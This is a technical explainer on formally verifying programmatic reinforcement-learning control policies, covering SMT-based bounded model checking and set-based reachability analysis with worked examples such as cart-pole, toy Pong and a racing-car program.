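# Verifying the Safety of Programmatic Control Policies with Formal Methods

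## What a programmatic policy is, and what it means to prove it safe

A control policy is a rule that takes the current state of a system, such as the position and speed of a cart, and returns an action, such as a push to the left. Engineers now often obtain policies by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network (a very large formula with many adjustable numbers) improves by trial and error in a simulator until it scores highly on a measure called the reward. These networks can perform well, but people cannot read them, and rare dangerous behaviour is hard to rule out. A programmatic policy is instead written in a symbolic language, as a decision tree, a list of rules, a formula or a few lines of code.

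Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Researchers have argued since 2018 that programmatic policies are better suited to this kind of proof than neural networks. The proof is difficult because each action changes the state, which then becomes the policy's next input. The policy and its environment together form a closed loop, and most safety requirements concern this loop rather than the policy alone.

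### The main forms

The plainest form is the decision tree, a set of nested threshold tests with an action at each leaf. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give an example for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley:

```
if position < 0.2498 and velocity > 0.0035
    then action 0
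    else action 2
```

The numbers 0 and 2 label two of the three actions the game allows. Each test compares one variable with a fixed number, so the tree divides the space of states into boxes and takes the same action everywhere inside a box. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports trees with 3 nodes (one test and two leaves) for keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, 769 for the Atari game Pong and 9,757 for a simulated running robot. The largest tree is still a programmatic policy, though few people would call it readable.

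When the action is a quantity such as a force, a constant at each leaf is crude. A tree can carry a linear formula at each leaf instead:

```
if angle <= c
    then force = a1*position + a2*velocity + a3*angle + a4*spin
    else force = b1*position + b2*velocity + b3*angle + b4*spin
```

Here c and all the a's and b's are fixed numbers. Inside each box, the policy is now a linear function of the state, which is still easy to reason about.

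A tree ensemble consists of several trees whose outputs are added, the action with the highest total being chosen. A made-up example with two trees:

```
tree 1: if distance < 2 then brake +3 else go +2
tree 2: if speed > 5    then brake +1 else go +2
```

At distance 1 and speed 3, "brake" has 3 points and "go" has 2, so the policy brakes. The action depends on the combination of leaves that a state reaches across all the trees. Each added tree multiplies the number of conceivable combinations, but many of them contain contradictory conditions, so no state can reach them.

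The most flexible form is a short program in a small language designed for the task. For the car-racing simulator TORCS, Verma and colleagues obtained this rule for the accelerator, here in simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
    then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM)
         + 0.01*(sum of the last five values of 0.44 - RPM)
         + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
    else the same formula with 0.40 in place of 0.44
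```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the middle of the track and RPM is the engine speed, both rescaled. Each branch is a PID controller, a standard controller that reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The program uses two of the simulator's 29 sensor readings. It also uses the last five engine speeds, so a verifier must treat the four older readings as part of the state. This raises the state dimension, the number of variables that describe the state, and so makes the verification problem larger even though the program is short.

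### Where such policies come from

Deep reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network's numbers by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to them improve the reward. Programs rarely have a usable gradient, because changing an if-statement can change the program's behavior abruptly. The most common workaround is imitation, in which the developer first trains a neural network and then fits a program to the network's choices. A program fitted only to the states the network visits will drift into states it has no data for. The developer therefore runs the program, records what the network would have done in the states the program reaches, adds these records to the data and fits the program again. VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, does this for decision trees and gives more weight to states where a wrong action would reduce the reward more.

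For richer languages, the fitting step is a search. Verma and colleagues had a person supply a sketch, which is a grammar that restricts the admissible programs. Their algorithm then searched among similar programs for the one whose outputs were closest to the network's. Without the network's guidance, the search found a program that took about twice as long per lap on the easier of two tracks, and in the twelve hours allowed it found no program that could finish a race on the harder one. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) alternate between improving a mixture of program and network by gradient steps and fitting a new program to the result.

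A programmatic policy can also be produced without imitation. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises the tree directly, on the grounds that the trees VIPER extracts do not strike the best balance between size and performance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate programs. People can also write the policy by hand, as control engineers did long before reinforcement learning. A verifier needs only the finished program, however it was produced.

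A safety proof about a program that imitates a neural network covers only the program, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the program, even if it is slower. The two behave differently. In TORCS, the program of Verma and colleagues lapped the easier track in about 62 seconds, compared with 54 for the network, and the harder one in about 159 seconds, compared with 110. On four tracks absent from training, the program finished and the network crashed every time.

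### The claim about "scalable symbolic methods"

Verma and colleagues described programmatic policies as "amenable to verification by symbolic methods" in the abstract of their 2018 paper, and later work often echoes the phrase. A year later, Verma changed "symbolic methods" to "scalable symbolic methods" in *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis* (2019), a two-page summary of his doctoral project. The phrase also appears in his thesis, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

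The 2018 paper uses "symbolic" in a fairly definite sense, pointing to symbolic execution, a technique from the 1970s for checking ordinary software. The checker runs the program with letters in place of numbers. At each if-statement, it follows both branches and records the condition that leads to each. Every path yields a formula for the output and the conditions under which that formula applies. An automatic solver then looks for values that meet those conditions and break the requirement. The accelerator program above has one if-statement, so the checker has two paths to consider.

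With this approach, Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property. One is a bound on the output. If the engine speed lies between 0 and 1 and the track position between −1 and 1, the acceleration command lies between −54.53 and 53.03. A reader can check this by hand. The output is largest, at about 50.5, when the engine speed has just dropped from 1 to 0, and smallest, at about −51.2, in the reverse case. The researchers noted that the bound has little use in TORCS because the simulator already cuts off extreme commands.

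The other property is smoothness. If the last few engine speeds differ from one another by less than 0.006 in total, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. Within one branch, the command changes by at most about 0.32. If the car crosses the threshold between the two steps, the target jumps from 0.44 to 0.40, which adds about 0.16. The total is 0.48, just inside the proven limit. About a third of that limit is needed only because of the if-statement, and such jumps often complicate the verification of programs with branches.

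Neither proof includes a model of the car or the track. The sensor readings are free variables within stated ranges, and the result does not rule out a crash.

"Scalable" has weaker support. The 2019 paper contains no experiment in which the program, the state dimension or the time span grows. It only compares the size of a three-line program with that of a network with three hidden layers of 600 nodes each. The 2018 paper adds that Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, had been tried only on networks up to 300 nodes wide, but it reports no attempt to run Reluplex on the racing network. Verma's full argument, given in the thesis, is that high-level building blocks make programs compact, compact objects are easier to verify, and networks are often too large for automated reasoning. This is plausible for the policy, but it leaves out the environment, whose equations don't get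 shorter when the policy does, and the number of steps over which errors and branches accumulate. Verma listed proofs of "more complex and useful properties" as future work. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of policies for moving around grids, still names verification algorithms as a natural next step.

### Stating the problem

A claim that a policy "is verified" means little until five things are fixed: the policy, a model of the environment, the set of allowed starts, the property and the horizon, which is the number of steps or length of time the proof covers. Write s for the state, π for the policy and f for the environment model, so that the next state is f(s, π(s)). Let S₀ be the set of starts, B the set of bad states and T the horizon. Safety then reads:

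> for every start s₀ in S₀ and every step t from 0 to T, the state sₜ lies outside B.

If the environment is uncertain, for example because of wind or sensor noise, the model allows several next states instead of one, and the proof has to cover all of them. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes the general scheme as a transition system, which consists of states, actions, permitted transitions and initial states. A behaviour is any sequence of states that the transitions permit. Verification requires every behaviour to be safe, whereas reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward, so a policy that crashes once in ten thousand runs may have an excellent average reward and still be unsafe.

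How much a proof establishes can depend on the choice of the five items. Bastani and colleagues proved that a 3-node tree policy keeps a cart's pole up for ten steps when all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. The proof used a linear approximation of the physics. The result is correct as stated, but it is much narrower than a proof that the pole never falls.

Some properties, such as robustness, concern only a single decision. Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state if changing every variable by up to ε leaves the action unchanged. For a decision tree, one can check this by computing the distance from that state to the nearest state in each leaf with a different action, then taking the smallest distance. For their Pong tree, this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 at five randomly chosen states. Another such property is a ban on certain actions in certain states.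 For example, a robot directly in front of a wall must never choose to move forward. Checking these properties requires no environment model, so Bastani and colleagues could check robustness for Atari Pong even though they had no equations for the game.

Other properties concern whole runs:

- A safety property requires that no run enters a bad state.
- A reach-avoid property requires that every run arrives at a goal without entering a bad state on the way, as when a car has to park without touching its neighbours.
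- Stability requires that runs from all starts in some region settle towards a target state as time goes on.

A policy can have one of these properties and lack another. The first cart-pole tree that Bastani and colleagues tested for stability earned a perfect reward but was not stable, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height. The same was true of the network the tree came from.

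A policy can also make safe individual decisions and still produce an unsafe run. For example, a robot that never accelerates towards a wall it is touching may still reach the wall too fast to stop. Earlier work on a small wheeled robot checked whether it would ever decide to move into a wall immediately ahead. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* checks whether it will ever move into a wall k steps ahead, so the verifier must follow the closed loop, and raising k makes the problem harder.

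### What a verifier can and cannot tell us

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe policy safe. It is complete if it can prove the safety of every safe policy. Soundness is essential but easy to achieve on its own, because a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Useful verifiers are designed to be sound while answering "unknown" as seldom as possible.

Much of the incompleteness comes from approximation. The reachable set contains all states that the closed loop can reach from any allowed starting state. This set is often too complicated to compute exactly, so many methods use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. If the larger set avoids all bad states, so does the true one, and the proof is valid. But the larger set may include bad states even when the true one has none, and then the proof fails although the system is safe. Suppose a car always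 passes a lamp post at a distance of one to two metres, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The smallest single interval that contains all its positions also contains the post, so a verifier that works with single intervals will raise a false alarm about a collision.

When a proof fails, the verifier may return a counterexample. Ideally, this is a concrete start state or run that reproduces the failure when replayed in the model. If the verifier uses over-approximation, it may return only a region of states that it could not prove safe, and someone must then check whether the region contains a real failure.

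Testing in a simulator, by contrast, can prove that a policy is unsafe in that model by finding a crash, but the absence of crashes proves nothing about untested starts, and continuous variables allow infinitely many of those. If 50 runs from independently drawn starts all succeed, the upper bound on the true failure rate is still almost 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and the bound holds only for the distribution from which the starts were drawn.

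Bastani and colleagues met this problem in a toy version of Pong with five state variables, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from leaving the bottom of the screen. They extracted a 31-node tree from a neural network, and the tree played perfectly in simulation. Then they wrote the question of whether it could lose as a formula and gave it to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. Z3 found a losing start in which the ball is close to the side of the screen, and the paddle jitters back and forth and can fail to reach it. The researchers tried two separate repairs, adding a test at the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer, and Z3 proved that no losing start remained after either one. The original network did not fail from the start where the tree lost, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed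 from others.

Simulation is still useful for searching for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. It requires less knowledge of the system than a proof does and works on larger systems. It often makes sense to simulate first, since trying to prove a policy safe is pointless if a few thousand runs would find a failure.

### A small system to compute with

The methods of proof are easiest to compare on an example small enough for pencil and paper. Take a single number x, the deviation of some machine from its set point. At each step the deviation grows by half, and the policy adds a correction u:

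```
environment:  x' = 1.5*x + u
policy:       if x <= 0 then u = +0.3 else u = -0.3
starts:       -0.1 <= x <= 0.2
safe set:     -1 <= x <= 1
```

Here x′ is the deviation one step later. The policy is a decision tree with one test and two leaves, and the state dimension is 1. The property is safety, which means that no run may leave the safe set. The horizon is unspecified for now, because proving safety for ten steps differs greatly from proving it for all future time.

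Without the policy, the system is unsafe. A deviation of 0.2 grows to 0.3, 0.45, 0.675 and then 1.0125, leaving the safe set after four steps. With the policy, the closed loop follows one of two straight lines, x′ = 1.5x + 0.3 when x is 0 or less and x′ = 1.5x − 0.3 when x is positive. The lines do not meet at the threshold, so a deviation of exactly 0 moves to 0.3, while one just above 0 moves almost to −0.3.

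## Turning the policy and its environment into a logical formula

The most direct way to prove a safety property is to write one formula describing a run of a fixed length that starts in an allowed state, follows the policy and the environment at every step, and reaches a bad state. A solver then searches for numbers that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe an unsafe run. If it proves that there are none, every run of that length is safe.

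Computer scientists call this bounded model checking, because the user fixes the number of steps in advance. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced it in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999) for finite systems such as digital circuits, whose states are strings of zeros and ones. Control policies deal with real numbers, such as positions and speeds, so an SMT solver replaces a purely logical one, but the construction is the same.

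### Building the formula

Every path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf corresponds to a conjunction, which is a list of conditions that must all hold. The Mountain Car tree quoted earlier has three paths:

```
position <  0.2498 and velocity >  0.0035 and action = 0
position <  0.2498 and velocity <= 0.0035 and action = 2
position >= 0.2498                        and action = 2
```

Joining the three lines with "or" gives a formula for the whole policy. Exactly one line applies in any given state.

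The next ingredient is the environment. In the small system with the deviation x, the tree has two paths and the environment computes x′ = 1.5x + u. Putting each path's action in place of u gives a formula for one step of the closed loop:

```
   (x <= 0 and x' = 1.5*x + 0.3)
or (x >  0 and x' = 1.5*x - 0.3)
```

To describe a longer run, one copies this formula once per time step and gives each copy fresh variables, so that the output of one step is the input of the next. The allowed starts go in front. At the end comes the negated property, because the solver is looking for a failure: the property requires every state to lie between −1 and 1, so its negation requires at least one state to lie outside. For two steps, the complete formula is:

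```
    -0.1 <= x0 <= 0.2
and ( (x0 <= 0 and x1 = 1.5*x0 + 0.3)
   or (x0 >  0 and x1 = 1.5*x0 - 0.3) )
and ( (x1 <= 0 and x2 = 1.5*x1 + 0.3)
   or (x1 >  0 and x2 = 1.5*x1 - 0.3) )
and ( x0 < -1 or x0 > 1 or x1 < -1 or x1 > 1
   or x2 < -1 or x2 > 1 )
```

This one is short enough to solve by hand. Each step has two branches, so there are four combinations, and fixing a combination leaves only linear equations and inequalities.

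| First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ ≤ 0 | x₁ ≤ 0 | impossible, because x₁ is at least 0.15 |
| x₀ ≤ 0 | x₁ > 0 | x₂ lies between −0.075 and 0.15 |
| x₀ > 0 | x₁ ≤ 0 | x₂ lies between −0.15 and 0.3 |
| x₀ > 0 | x₁ > 0 | impossible, because x₁ is at most 0 |

No combination takes x anywhere near 1 or −1. The formula has no solution, and the policy is safe for two steps.

An SMT solver works in much the same way but avoids listing all the combinations. It chooses branches one at a time and passes the resulting inequalities to a procedure for linear arithmetic. When the inequalities contradict each other, the solver identifies the few that conflict and rules out every combination containing them. A ten-step version of the formula has 1,024 combinations, and the contradiction in the first row of the table removes a quarter of them at once.

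If all the arithmetic is linear, this process is exact, so the method is sound and complete for the given model and horizon. Given enough time and memory, it either proves safety or returns a real unsafe run.

### What happens after the last step

If we widen the small system's range of starting states to run from −0.61 to 0.61, the solver finds no unsafe run with a horizon of nine steps. With a horizon of ten, it can return a run that starts at 0.61 and passes through 0.615 and 0.6225. This run is still inside the safe set at step 9, at about 0.984, but leaves it at step 10, when it reaches about 1.18.

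The cause is a balance point at 0.6, where the growth of the deviation cancels the correction. A run that starts below 0.6 stays below it, but if a run starts slightly above, its distance from 0.6 grows by 50% at each step. Although the nine-step proof is correct, every run that starts above 0.6 eventually becomes unsafe.

Simulation could easily miss this failure too. Only runs that start beyond about 0.607 on either side leave the safe set within ten steps, and those starting points make up half a per cent of the range. The chance that fifty random ten-step runs would all stay safe is more than three in four.

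*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes the usual way to raise the bound. The user increases the number of steps until an error appears, the problem becomes too hard for the solver, or the bound reaches the completeness threshold. For a simple safety property, this threshold is the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state, so checking beyond it can't reveal new errors. Every finite system has such a threshold, though it's often hard to compute.

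A system with continuous variables may have no single horizon that is long enough for every start range. The small example has none, because shrinking the start range so that it ends closer to 0.6 keeps delaying the first failure. When the range ends at 0.600001, the first failure occurs at step 32.

A sufficient horizon does exist for chips, but in realistic designs it is usually too hard to compute or too long to check, so designers have mostly used the method to find errors rather than to prove their absence. Biere and colleagues reported that the method tended to outperform the older technique up to about 60 to 80 steps, depending on the design and the solver.

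### Toy Pong: a bounded check with an unlimited conclusion

A formula that covers a bounded number of steps can sometimes show how the system behaves for all time. Bastani and colleagues did this for the toy Pong game in which Z3 found a losing starting state.

The state consists of the ball's two-dimensional position and velocity and the paddle's position. The ball moves in straight lines without friction and bounces perfectly off the walls and the paddle. The policy is the 31-node tree, which has 16 leaves. The next state is a linear function of the current one within any region of the state space where the tree takes a single action and the ball is in a single situation, such as free flight or a bounce off the left wall. The closed loop is therefore piecewise linear, which suits the solver.

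The researchers asked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, rather than whether the paddle ever misses. If the ball always returns, the same argument applies after each return, so the game never ends. The screen is 20 units high, and they assumed that the ball always moves vertically by more than 1 unit per step, so a trip down the screen and back takes at most 40 steps. Without a minimum speed, a ball could sink arbitrarily slowly and no finite number of copies would be enough.

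In symbols, let Y₀ be the set of states with the ball in the upper half. The property is:

If s₀ is in Y₀ and each of s₁, …, s₄₀ follows from the state before it, then at least one of s₁, …, s₄₀ is in Y₀.

Z3 received the negation, which describes a ball that starts in the upper half and stays out of it for the next 40 steps. The researchers simplified the formula slightly by considering only balls that start by moving downwards and requiring only that the ball end up moving upwards.

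A solution to the formula gives the ball's exact position and velocity, so the researchers could replay the losing start that Z3 found and see which decision caused it. Of the two repairs described earlier, one adds a test that selects a safer action in that region, and the other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. Each check took just under five seconds, including the two that proved the repaired versions correct.

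Lengthening the paddle changed the game environment without changing the policy. That is legitimate when the designer controls the hardware, but it would not help if the paddle's length were fixed.

### Cart-pole: ten steps of simplified physics

This return argument doesn't work for the cart-pole task, because Bastani and colleagues trained the policy to drive the cart steadily to the right, so the cart never comes back to where it started. They wanted to prove that the pole never leans too far, but to keep the formula manageable for Z3, they limited it to the ten steps and linear physics mentioned earlier.

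The true equations of motion are nonlinear. The linear model that replaced them, s′ = As + Ba, is a good approximation while the pole is nearly upright. Here s is the state, a is the push on the cart, and A and B are fixed tables of numbers. Z3 then proved the 3-node tree safe in 1.5 seconds.

Ten steps is a twentieth of the 200-step episodes on which the researchers scored the policy. A bad enough policy can fail within ten steps, since Verma and colleagues list 8 as the lowest reward in the standard version of the task, which awards one point per step. But passing is weak evidence of safety over the other 190 steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked six cart-pole policies that all pass at ten steps, and found concrete runs that fail before step 200 for two of them, both trees made with VIPER. For one of these trees, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to a failure.

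The linear approximation leaves a different gap. The proof does not account for the difference between the approximate and true motion, so strictly speaking it applies only to the approximate equations. Bastani and colleagues suggested enclosing the true equations between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, but did not carry this out. A proof that covers everything between the bounds would also cover the true equations. They proved stability for a separate cart-pole tree by other means.

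### Mixtures of expert trees

Each test in a decision tree compares one variable with a number, so the boundaries between actions run parallel to the axes. The tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, and a finer staircase needs more nodes. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid on which the best action depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. A tree trained with VIPER needs 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid.

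Their alternative is a mixture of expert trees. A gating function divides the state space with slanted boundaries and assigns each part to its own decision tree, called an expert. On the grid, two experts separated by one slanted line were enough at every size they tried.

The difficulty is that the gating function contains exponentials. With E experts, the weight of expert i in state x is

> exp(θᵢ·x) / (exp(θ₁·x) + … + exp(θ_E·x)),

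where each θ is a list of learned numbers and θ·x is a weighted sum of the state variables. SMT solvers have no efficient procedure for such expressions, and Vasic and colleagues found that a direct translation makes the formula prohibitively complex. They got round this by letting only the expert with the largest weight decide. All the weights share the same denominator, and the exponential function always increases, so the largest weight belongs to the expert with the largest θᵢ·x. Finding it takes only comparisons between weighted sums, and these are linear. The trick fails for the version of the model that averages the experts' outputs, because there the actual weights matter.

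For cart-pole, the best mixture had two experts with no tests of their own, which makes the whole policy a single line:

```
if 2.18*position + 7.22*velocity + 20.64*angle + 25.33*spin > -1
    then push right
    else push left
```

Here "spin" is the speed at which the pole's angle changes. The best VIPER tree in the same comparison was six levels deep and matched the original network's choices slightly less closely. Both earned the maximum reward.

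Vasic and colleagues verified their cart-pole mixtures over ten steps with linear physics, the same assumptions Bastani and colleagues used, and every mixture passed. The checks took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than the depth of their trees did. The proofs have the same two limitations as the earlier one, but they extend the range of policies that the solver can handle.

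### Checks that need no environment

The formula is much smaller when the property concerns a single decision, because it contains only one copy of the policy and does not need to encode the environment.

This is how Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of their 769-node tree for Atari Pong. Take a state s₀ and a leaf whose action differs from the one the tree chooses at s₀. The smallest change that could push the state into that leaf is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every condition is linear:

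> minimise ε over all states s and all ε ≥ 0, such that
> - s passes every threshold test on the path to the leaf, and
> - |sᵢ − s₀,ᵢ| ≤ ε for every variable i.

The smallest answer over all such leaves is the robustness of the tree at s₀. (The paper prints "max" in the program, but only the minimum makes sense, since ε could otherwise grow without limit.)

The calculation takes little computation because the tests on a path describe a box, and finding the distance to a box involves no branching. The distance ε is the furthest that any one variable has to move to enter its range in the box. In the Mountain Car tree, a car at position 0.1 with velocity 0.01 gets action 0. Two leaves have the other action. The velocity must fall by 0.0065 to reach one of them, and the position must rise by 0.1498 to reach the other. The policy's action therefore cannot change until some variable moves by at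 least 0.0065.

A tree with n nodes and d variables has at most n leaves, and each distance takes about d operations, so the total work is proportional to n times d (*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, 2023). Chen, Zhang and colleagues also give a linear-time algorithm for one tree in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019). They note that the problem becomes NP-complete for ensembles, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

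The measured times are consistent with this. Bastani and colleagues needed just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. An older imitation method had produced a tree about ten times as large, with 7,967 nodes, and it took them 36 to 40 seconds, about thirteen times as long.

They then ran the network verifier Reluplex on a neural network for the same game, at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The tree's answers were also more precise, to within 0.00001 compared with 0.1 for the network.

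This is good evidence that robustness at a point is easier to compute for a tree of this size than it was for that network with a 2017 tool. But the researchers trained that network separately, on the same seven-dimensional state that the tree uses, because the network from which they had extracted the tree reads screen images. They also report no attempt to repeat the closed-loop checks of Pong and cart-pole with a network, so these experiments can't show how the two kinds of policy compare over whole runs.

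The car-racing proofs by Verma and colleagues belong to the same family. A bound on the output needs one copy of the program. Smoothness needs two copies, the second of which reads a history shifted by one step. With one if-statement in the accelerator program, that makes four combinations of branches. The steering program found alongside it has no if-statement at all:

```
steering = 0.97*(0 - TrackPos)
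           + 0.05*(sum of the last five values of 0 - TrackPos)
           + 49.98*(previous TrackPos - TrackPos)
```

For track positions between −1 and 1, Verma and colleagues give a limit of 101.08 on the size of the steering command. This limit is exact, because the command reaches it when three readings of −1 are followed by a reading of 1 and then another of −1. The first term then contributes 0.97, the second 0.15 and the third 99.96. The paper doesn't name the solver or report the running time. Running time is hardly an issue for programs this small, but the result doesn't show how the approach would perform on larger ones.

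### Why the formula becomes too hard

The formula grows in proportion to the number of paths and the number of steps, since each step adds one more copy, so its length is rarely the obstacle. The number of ways to combine the paths grows much faster, because a policy with L leaves allows up to L^T sequences of leaves over T steps. This is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the cart-pole tree. For the Pong tree it is 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, before counting the different kinds of bounce.

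Z3 still needed less than five seconds for Pong, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to the running time. The ball follows a simple course and can be in only one place at a time, which presumably rules out nearly all sequences early in the search. In a system where small differences at the start lead to many different sequences of actions, the solver finds fewer contradictions that rule out sequences and may have to examine a large share of the combinations. It's hard to tell in advance which kind of system a given one is. The slowest check for the expert mixtures took almost thirty times as long with eight experts as with two, which gives some idea of how quickly running times can grow.

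Each extra state variable also adds an unknown to every copy, so a program that uses past values, like the racing program, would take more computation to check in closed loop than expected from its length.

Nonlinear arithmetic can make even a single combination of branches hard to check. With linear conditions, checking one combination is routine. With polynomials, a solver can still decide every case in principle, but the worst-case running time rises steeply with the number of variables. No algorithm can decide every formula with sines, and whether one exists for formulas with exponentials is an open question. Repeated steps add to the difficulty by raising the degree of the polynomials. If the environment squares a variable at each step, the state after ten steps is a polynomial of degree 1,024 in the starting state.

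Most physical systems have equations of this sort, and those for pendulums and robot arms include sines and cosines. Bastani and colleagues proposed replacing the cart-pole equations with linear pieces, so that the problem can again be expressed in linear arithmetic. But each piece adds a branch, and these branches multiply with the policy's own at every step, so a closer approximation, which needs more pieces, makes the search larger.

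The method was far from handling harder control problems, as the largest tree in their paper shows. This tree controls the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the neural network it imitated. It has 9,757 nodes, including 4,879 leaves that would each appear in every copy of the step formula, and the runner's motion depends on joints and on contact between its feet and the ground. Bastani and colleagues presented the tree as evidence that VIPER can learn good policies for such tasks, but they did not try to verify it.

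## Propagating sets of states through the policy

While an SMT solver searches for a single unsafe run, reachability analysis works with whole sets of states. It starts with all the allowed initial states, computes the set of states they can reach in one step, checks whether it contains any unsafe states, and repeats. By over-approximating these sets, it can also handle the sine functions that stop an SMT solver, at the risk of false alarms.

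### Two steps by hand

For a decision-tree policy, one round of the analysis goes like this:

1. Cut the current set along the policy's tests, so that the policy takes a single action throughout each piece.
2. Push each piece through the environment's equations under its own action.
3. Compare the new pieces with the bad set. If one of them overlaps it, stop and report that piece. Otherwise start again with the new pieces.

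For the small system with the deviation x, two rounds look as follows. A round bracket means that the end point itself is excluded.

```
starts         [-0.1, 0.2]
cut at 0       [-0.1, 0]  with u = +0.3     (0, 0.2]  with u = -0.3
after step 1   [0.15, 0.3]                  (-0.3, 0]
after step 2   [-0.075, 0.15]               (-0.15, 0.3]
```

The second step needs no cut because each piece already lies on one side of the threshold. The final ranges match those from the case-by-case solution of the two-step formula. All the pieces stay between −0.3 and 0.3, far from the limits at −1 and 1.

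If the verifier skips the cut, it must allow for every pairing of a state between −0.1 and 0.2 with a correction between −0.3 and 0.3. That includes a deviation of 0.2 with a correction of +0.3, a pairing the policy never produces. The enclosure is [−0.45, 0.6] after one step and [−0.975, 1.2] after two. The second enclosure crosses the limit at 1, so the verifier raises an alarm even though the system is safe.

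With the cuts, computing two steps is enough to prove safety for any number of steps. The starting states and the two pieces after step 1 together fill the range from −0.3 to 0.3, and the pieces after step 2 lie inside it. The second step therefore reaches no new states, so later steps cannot either. This is a fixpoint, and the range is an inductive invariant, a safe set that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave.

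### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

Every piece is an interval when the state has one variable, but with several variables the reachable set can have slanted or curved sides, and the verifier needs a format for storing it. The verifier must be able to split the stored set at a test and advance it through the dynamics, and the common formats handle only one of these operations exactly.

A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable. A threshold test on one variable splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes. The dynamics are harder to represent exactly. Suppose each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees and the starting states fill a square box. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest box around it is 1.41 times as wide. Each later step rotates the enlarged box and widens it by the same factor. After eight steps, the true set is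 back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. An oscillating spring does much the same to its position and speed. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect, and *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) notes that users of boxes often have to split them to limit it, which creates more pieces to track.

A zonotope stores a centre c and a list of directions g₁, …, g_p, called generators. It contains all points of the form

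> c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, with every α between −1 and 1.

Two generators in the plane give a parallelogram, and further ones add pairs of parallel sides. A linear step transforms only the centre and the generators, and the result is exact, so the rotating square returns to its original size after eight steps. The weakness of zonotopes is that cutting one may not produce another. If a test cuts the tilted square along its diagonal, each half is a triangle, which isn't a zonotope because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The verifier therefore has to enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope.

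One remedy is to add linear equations that the α's must satisfy. The result is a constrained zonotope, which *Ellipsotopes* (2021) lists as exact under both linear maps and intersections. Checking whether two such sets overlap requires solving a linear program, whereas checking two boxes requires only a few comparisons of endpoints.

Taylor models can represent curved sets, using a polynomial and an interval that bounds the remaining error. For example, the points (a, a²) for a between −1 and 1, with a margin of 0.1 up and down, form a curved band that no box or zonotope matches well. If the environment's equations contain sines, the verifier approximates them with polynomials and includes the approximation error in the interval. However, cutting the band at a threshold generally leaves a shape that is not a Taylor model.

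Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, compared which operations each format can carry out without loss, and proposed a new format that adds equations to polynomial sets. For the two operations needed here, the formats differ as follows:

| Format | Cut at a threshold test | Dynamics without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Box | exact | each variable scaled and shifted on its own |
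| Zonotope | needs an enclosure | linear |
| Constrained zonotope | exact | linear |
| Taylor model | needs an enclosure | polynomial |
| Constrained polynomial zonotope | exact | polynomial |

Kochdumper and Althoff show that, for the set representation in the last row, the computation needed for each operation is at most polynomial in the size of the set's description. But that description grows as cuts and steps accumulate, so a long run can still require a lot of computation.

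König and colleagues use boxes for cart-pole and zonotopes for a version of Mountain Car in which the engine force can take any value in a range. They recommend zonotopes when the dynamics strongly couple the variables, and boxes when the tree's many cuts cause more of the error.

### How the pieces multiply

A set that overlaps the regions of all 16 leaves in the toy Pong tree splits into 16 pieces. If each piece overlaps all 16 regions at the next step, there are then 256 pieces. After ten steps the count could reach 16¹⁰, or about 10¹². Storing that many boxes in five variables would take nearly 90 terabytes.

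Few systems come close to this, because a piece splits only when it straddles a boundary, and small pieces usually don't. The number of pieces can still grow quickly, so verifiers try to remove some after each step.

The third step of the small system shows how. Both pieces now straddle 0, so the verifier cuts them and obtains four:

```
from [-0.075, 0.15]:   [0.1875, 0.3]   and  (-0.3, -0.075]
from (-0.15, 0.3]:     (0.075, 0.3]    and  (-0.3, 0.15]
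```

Each piece in the upper line lies inside the piece below it. The verifier can drop the upper two because every run from them is also a run from the larger pieces. This leaves two pieces and loses no precision. König and colleagues remove duplicate and contained pieces this way, provided that the same action produced both. The verifier still ran out of memory in some of their cart-pole checks before reaching a verdict.

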